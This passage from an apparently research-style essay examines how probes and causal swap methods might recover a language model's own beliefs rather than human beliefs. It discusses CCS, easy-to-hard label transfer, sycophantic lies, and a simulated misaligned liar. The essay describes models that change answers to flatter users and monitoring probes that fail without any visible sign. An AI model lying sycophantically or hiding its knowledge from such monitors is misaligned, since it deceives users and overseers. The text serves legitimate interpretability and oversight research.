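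A search by swaps is more constrained because it trains no reporter. It can find people's beliefs only if the model already represents them along a direction that its answers depend on. This is quite plausible for a chat model trained on people's ratings. Suppose such a model stores both a truth value and a prediction of what people would say, but its answers depend only on the prediction. Swapping the truth value then never changes an answer, so it scores 50% on a balanced set of easy pairs, while swapping the prediction scores 100%. A probe fitted to the same labels could use either feature equally well, but training on swaps would select the prediction, which is the wrong one. More varied prompts would help only if some of them led the model to answer from the stored truth value.

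Trusted labels can still rule out the mistaken beliefs of people who know less than the labeler. But Christiano and colleagues worry about a model that knows more than any labeler.

### Choosing a feature instead of teaching one

Labels may need to do less than the objection assumes. In *How "Discovering Latent Knowledge..." Fits Into a Broader Alignment Scheme*, a companion post to the CCS paper, Burns (2022) conjectured that a language model far more capable than people would consistently represent only a few features that resemble truth. These might include whether a statement is true and whether people would call it true. But the model would have little reason to track whether Bill Gates would agree, unless a prompt mentioned him.

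An unsupervised search could then list these features by finding one, then another uncorrelated with it, and so on. Burns expected that identifying the model's own view would take one to three more bits of information, enough to distinguish between two and eight candidates. He thought even ten bits, or 1,024 candidates, would be manageable.

If this is right, labels are needed only to pick one feature from a short list, not to teach anything about truth, and a handful may be enough. But they have to cover statements on which the candidate features differ. The model's view and people's view differ only where people are ignorant or mistaken, so the few labels the search needs are the hardest ones to get.

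Burns therefore suggests making this choice without labels, using an idea he credits to Beth Barnes. The investigator picks questions that the model can answer and people can't. A feature for what people would say should come out near 50/50, while a feature for what the model believes should give confident answers. A commenter objected that people are often confident when they are wrong, for instance when someone has deceived them, so a simulation of them would be confident too. Burns replied that the investigator can choose questions on which people have no real opinion.

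That answers the objection but assumes that a confident reading reflects knowledge. Canavan and colleagues' test, which mixed mathematics with political opinions, gives reason to doubt this. They measured how much of the variance in each method's scores came from the mathematics, where 50% means the method is equally confident about both. No label-free or easy-labeled method reached 60%, even though some ranked correct solutions above incorrect ones more than 80% of the time.

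A capable model might also represent what a misaligned AI would say, and such an AI could be just as confident as the model itself. Burns suggests another test for this case, in which the investigator has two candidates, one for the model's own view and one for the simulated liar's, but doesn't know which is which. The statements on which they disagree are the lies. A deliberate liar has to keep track of its lies, so the activations behind the liar's answers should predict the disagreements better than the activations behind the honest answers. Burns calls this a rough sketch, and it assumes that the investigator can separate the two sets of activations.

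Listing the candidates is also hard. Roger (2023), in *What Discovering Latent Knowledge Did and Did Not Find*, ran CCS repeatedly and found many directions that classified statements well. But when he removed a single direction, the difference between the average activations of the two classes, both CCS and supervised probes did no better than chance. That direction evidently contained all the information a linear probe could use, and each run of CCS had captured only part of it. Several accurate directions can therefore be parts of one feature, and counting them separately would overestimate the number of candidates. *My Reservations about Discovering Latent Knowledge* also raises the concern that if future systems are good at playing roles, their operators will struggle to tell which truth-like feature is the system's own knowledge.

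Another researcher commented under the post that adding labels could only make such a search more likely to succeed, but that anyone who needs them for good performance should probably assume overfitting. The warning is sound for a probe that fits thousands of weights to a few dozen labels, but it applies less when the labels only choose among eight candidates, because so few options leave little room to fit chance patterns in the labels. Held-out pairs also reveal ordinary overfitting. But if a direction has fitted the labelers' mistaken beliefs, held-out pairs labeled by the same people won't reveal it.

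The commenter was unsure whether to train a probe on consistency and check it with labels, or train it on labels and check it for consistency. Burns doubted that the consistency check would add much information. Theorems by Farquhar and colleagues support his doubt, since they show that many features other than truth are perfectly consistent.

The commenter also argues that how simply the model represents truth may matter more than whether the search uses labels. If truth lies along a straight line, reporting it is much simpler than working out which false answer people would accept, and either kind of search has a good chance of finding it. If the representation is complicated, neither search is likely to find it. Burns estimated a 75–80% chance that either future models will represent the truth even of questions people can't answer, or developers can easily make them do so. The commenter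 gave better than even odds that reporting the truth would remain the simpler strategy, at least for some time after models pass human level.

Burns also guessed that the models of 2022 might represent little more than what a person would say is true. Experiments on such a model can't show whether a search would pick out the model's own view rather than a person's, because the model has no separate view to find.

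### Easy labels on harder data

The 2026 experiments by Canavan and colleagues test several of these replies directly. Their easy-labeled method fits a probe to Marks and Tegmark's number comparisons and applies it unchanged to harder material. They compared it with label-free methods, including CCS and EleutherAI's baseline, known as the principal component. (As in the original test of CCS, labels decided which end of each label-free direction meant "true".)

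They also tried combining the unlabeled hard data with the easy, labeled number comparisons. In one version, they trained a single probe on the CCS loss for the hard data plus an ordinary supervised loss for the number comparisons. Another version, which comes close to Burns's proposal, takes 128 or 256 random probes or principal components of the hard data and weights each by how often it ranks a true number comparison above a false one. A component that does so 90% of the time gets about 20 times the weight of one that does so 60% of the time.

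The first challenge was a distracting feature. For each mathematics problem, Llama 3.1 8B had to judge one correct and one incorrect solution, and the researchers altered one of the two at random. When the prompt mentioned a character who agreed with that solution, most methods lost more than ten percentage points of accuracy. Most lost less than five points with extra punctuation and less than two with a change of tense. The researchers suspect that the character's agreement lowered accuracy most because it is the most salient feature to the model.

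On the PolitiFact statements, every method except the ensembles of principal components tracked political leaning more closely than correctness. This is mildly encouraging for choosing among candidates, but less so for the plain easy-labeled probe, which was trained on statements with no political content and still sorted political statements mainly by their leaning. Results were similar when the methods were used to judge whether online comments were sexually explicit. All except repeated prompting tracked toxicity about as closely as explicitness, or more closely.

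The researchers next tested training data with few or no examples of one class. They used sequences of safe and malicious computer commands and varied the safe share from 50% to 100%. When at least 99% were safe, no method that learned from these data scored above 0.75 at ranking safe sequences above malicious ones. The easy-labeled probe doesn't train on these data, so the imbalance can't affect it. It scored 0.87 on the 70-billion-parameter model, even though it was trained only on comparisons of numbers. On the 8-billion-parameter model it scored 0.67, below the 0.75 that CCS reached there with balanced data.

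On the mathematics problems, CCS and the principal component did at least as well when every solution in the training set was wrong as they did with balanced data. This was unexpected, because "Yes" is then always the false answer and "No" the true one, so subtracting the average activation for each answer, as CCS does, should remove information about truth along with the answer word. When every solution was correct, they did significantly worse, as expected.

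No method was reliable across all the challenges, and the combinations helped only in some cases. The tests don't cover every version of the easy-label reply, because the easy set contained only one kind of statement. Preliminary runs with more of Marks and Tegmark's data gave similar results, but only on the mathematics problems with added features. The tests also didn't include fine-tuning or weak-to-strong methods.

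Their most serious warning is about failures that nobody notices. They could measure the errors because they had correct labels for the hard data. Such labels don't exist in the situations where people want to use these methods, and a probe gives no sign when it sorts statements by political leaning instead of truth.

### What unlabeled bases can add

All the methods in that study read a model's output or activations, and none trained a direction on its causal effect. Training on swaps might have caught the political error, because the hard statements could have served as bases without labels.

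Suppose the first coordinate of an activation is the truth value and the second is political leaning, and the model's answer depends only on the first. Number comparisons have a leaning of 0, so labels on them can't penalize a direction for including some leaning. Let the direction be $u = (0.8, 0.6)$ and the source be a true comparison, $(1, 0)$. The table applies the interchange formula to three false bases.

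| Base | Activation | Reading along $u$ before the swap | Truth coordinate after the swap | Answer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Number comparison | $(-1, 0)$ | $-0.8$ | $0.28$ | TRUE |
| Political statement, leaning one way | $(-1, 3)$ | $1.0$ | $-1.16$ | FALSE |
| Political statement, leaning the other way | $(-1, -3)$ | $-2.6$ | $1.72$ | TRUE |

The answer should be TRUE each time because the source is true. The direction passes when tested only on number comparisons, but it fails on half of the political bases. The failure also indicates an error in the direction's readings, because the false statement in the middle row gets 1.0, while a true comparison gets 0.8. The investigator can discover all this without knowing whether either political statement is true. Further training on such bases would push $u$ towards $(1, 0)$, where the swap works in every row.

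So unlabeled bases can confirm that a direction drives the answers to hard questions. They can also remove features that vary among the hard statements and would distort the readings, as long as the model's answers don't depend on those features.

The proviso matters because the model's answer might depend on the sum of the two coordinates, so that the model calls a political statement true partly because of its leaning. Swapping along $(1, 0)$ would then leave the base's leaning of 3 or −3 in place, which outweighs the truth value and makes half of the answers wrong. Swapping along $(1, 1)/\sqrt{2}$ would replace the whole sum and get every answer right. Training would therefore choose this diagonal, which mixes truth with politics.

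The same thing happens if the model answers hard questions according to what people believe. Swaps into unlabeled bases then identify the belief direction, with perfect interchange accuracy. These swaps can show what the model's answers to those questions depend on, but we can't tell whether that is truth without labels for at least some statements where truth and belief differ.

### From facts to flattery

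Transfer may also fail when the questions are easy but the reason for answering changes. In *The Truthfulness Spectrum Hypothesis*, Ying, Ravfogel and colleagues (2026) trained probes on five kinds of truth: definitions, empirical facts, logic, facts within fiction, and ethics. A Gemini model wrote about 1,200 statements for each of the first four, and the ethical statements came from an existing collection. In Llama-3.3-70B, a probe trained on any one kind scored above 0.95 on that kind and also did well on the others.

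They then tested the probes on sycophantic lies, in which a model changes its answer to please the user. The model first answered science and mathematics questions with no user information, then answered them again with a short biography in which the user claimed expertise and stated an answer. If the model switched to the user's answer, the researchers counted the new answer as a lie. The probes scored about 0.55 on these cases, barely better than guessing.

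Some of the changed answers may not have been lies, since a prompt saying that a mathematician prefers answer A is evidence that A is correct. But in the pretrained model, probes trained on the four nonethical kinds together scored 0.74 on sycophantic lies, compared with 0.62 in the chat version. In the chat version of a smaller Llama model, the score was 0.59. Probes trained on easily labeled statements therefore generalized worst in chat models, which are the ones people talk to, and to sycophantic lies, which people especially want to detect.

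The probes also scored about 0.55 after a prompt that told the model to pretend to be dishonest. The scoring counts a true statement as the lie, because it goes against the user's request. A probe that tracked literal truth would therefore score close to 0, and one that tracked obedience close to 1. The result suggests that the probes had largely stopped tracking either.

Training on all the domains together, including both kinds of lying, restored high performance on all of them. So a linear probe that covers both facts and flattery exists, although training on factual labels alone had not found it. Comparing the model's two answers was enough to produce the missing labels, so nobody had to answer questions beyond human ability. But the investigator had to know about sycophantic lying to collect examples, and Ying and colleagues warn that new kinds of deception may evade even a broadly trained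 detector.

They also found a measure that predicts transfer between domains almost perfectly. It compares the weights $w_A$ and $w_B$ of two probes, taking into account how much the test activations vary in each direction:

$$\text{Cos}_\Sigma(w_A, w_B) = \frac{w_A^\top \Sigma\, w_B}{\sqrt{w_A^\top \Sigma\, w_A}\,\sqrt{w_B^\top \Sigma\, w_B}}$$

Here $\Sigma$ is the covariance matrix of the test activations. For example, $(1, 1)$ and $(1, -1)$ are perpendicular, so their ordinary cosine is 0. If the two coordinates are uncorrelated and have variances of 100 and 1, the new measure is 99/101, or 0.98. Across pairs of domains, the new measure explained 98% of the variation in transfer, compared with 56% for the ordinary cosine.

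The formula is the correlation between the two probes' readings on the test data. That makes the result less surprising, because a probe whose readings closely follow those of an accurate probe must be fairly accurate too. The formula also doesn't remove the need for labels, since predicting transfer to a new domain requires an accurate probe for that domain. The correlation is still useful for comparing candidate directions on unlabeled hard statements, because if it is close to 1, the choice between them hardly matters for those statements.

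The steering results are less favorable to a single causal truth direction. Ying and colleagues used repeated erasure to separate directions that work across all domains from directions that work in only one. They added a multiple of each to the activations of Llama-3.1-8B while it processed 1,024 factual questions, each with the right answer and a wrong one of the same type. The change in $\log P(\text{right}) - \log P(\text{wrong})$ averaged +0.05 for the domain-specific directions and −0.07 for the general one.

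These effects were small. If the right answer starts out four times as likely as the wrong one, they change the ratio to about 4.2 and 3.7. They were larger, at about +0.10 and −0.11, when the model already gave the right answer a high probability, and minimal when it gave the wrong answer a higher probability. The helpful directions made the wrong answer less likely but did not make the right one more likely.

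Ying and colleagues offer two explanations. The general direction may be a mixture of domain-specific ones that is useful for monitoring but isn't part of how the model answers. Or the test may have been unfair, because its questions were purely factual while the general direction also contains information about sycophancy. The sycophancy-specific direction did even more harm than the general one, which supports the second explanation.

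A third possible cause is the fitting method. All these directions come from probes, and a probe can be accurate even if its direction has little influence on the answers. Training one direction on swaps from all but one of the domains, then testing it on the remaining domain, would show whether a general causal direction exists. Neither Ying and colleagues nor Canavan and colleagues trained directions this way.

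### Rehearsing the unanswerable case

Nobody can score a direction on questions that have no known answers, but researchers can reserve some known answers for testing. For instance, people without specialist knowledge could label the sources, and specialists could then label statements on which the two groups disagree. If the direction matches the specialists' labels on those statements, it represents something other than the non-specialists' beliefs.

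Models trained to make mistakes on cue, such as EleutherAI's, which make systematic errors for "Bob" but not for "Alice", allow a stricter rehearsal. An investigator could train on easy questions in "Alice" prompts, where the answers are trustworthy, and test on hard questions in "Bob" prompts, where they are not. EleutherAI's directions did poorly on "Bob" prompts, but the scores were averaged over layers, so some layers could have done much better. Those directions also came from reading activations, not from swaps.

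A causal version would take a hard statement in a "Bob" prompt as the source and an easy one in an "Alice" prompt as the base. Suppose the hard statement is true, the model wrongly answers FALSE to it, and the base is false. If the model answered TRUE after the swap, that would mean the direction carries the truth. If it still answered FALSE, the direction could be carrying the error or doing nothing, so the test also needs true bases, as it does with lying sources. Success would be good evidence, but not conclusive, because a model that has learned to err when the prompt contains a particular name may keep the correct answer intact in a way that a model imitating people does not.

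Forecasts avoid this artificiality because nobody knows the answer when they are made. The investigator saves a model's activations for statements about next month's events, along with people's predictions, and labels the statements when the month is over. Suppose the model's stored expectations are right 80% of the time and people's predictions 70%, and the two disagree on 30% of the statements. The model is then right in two-thirds of the disagreements. About 83 forecasts would give 25 disagreements. Between the direction that carries the model's expectations and the one that carries people's predictions, a majority vote over those 25 would pick the model's about 96% of the time. The outcomes thus provide the labels that Burns's short list of candidates lacks. They can't rule out a direction that carries the opinions of people who forecast as well as the model does.
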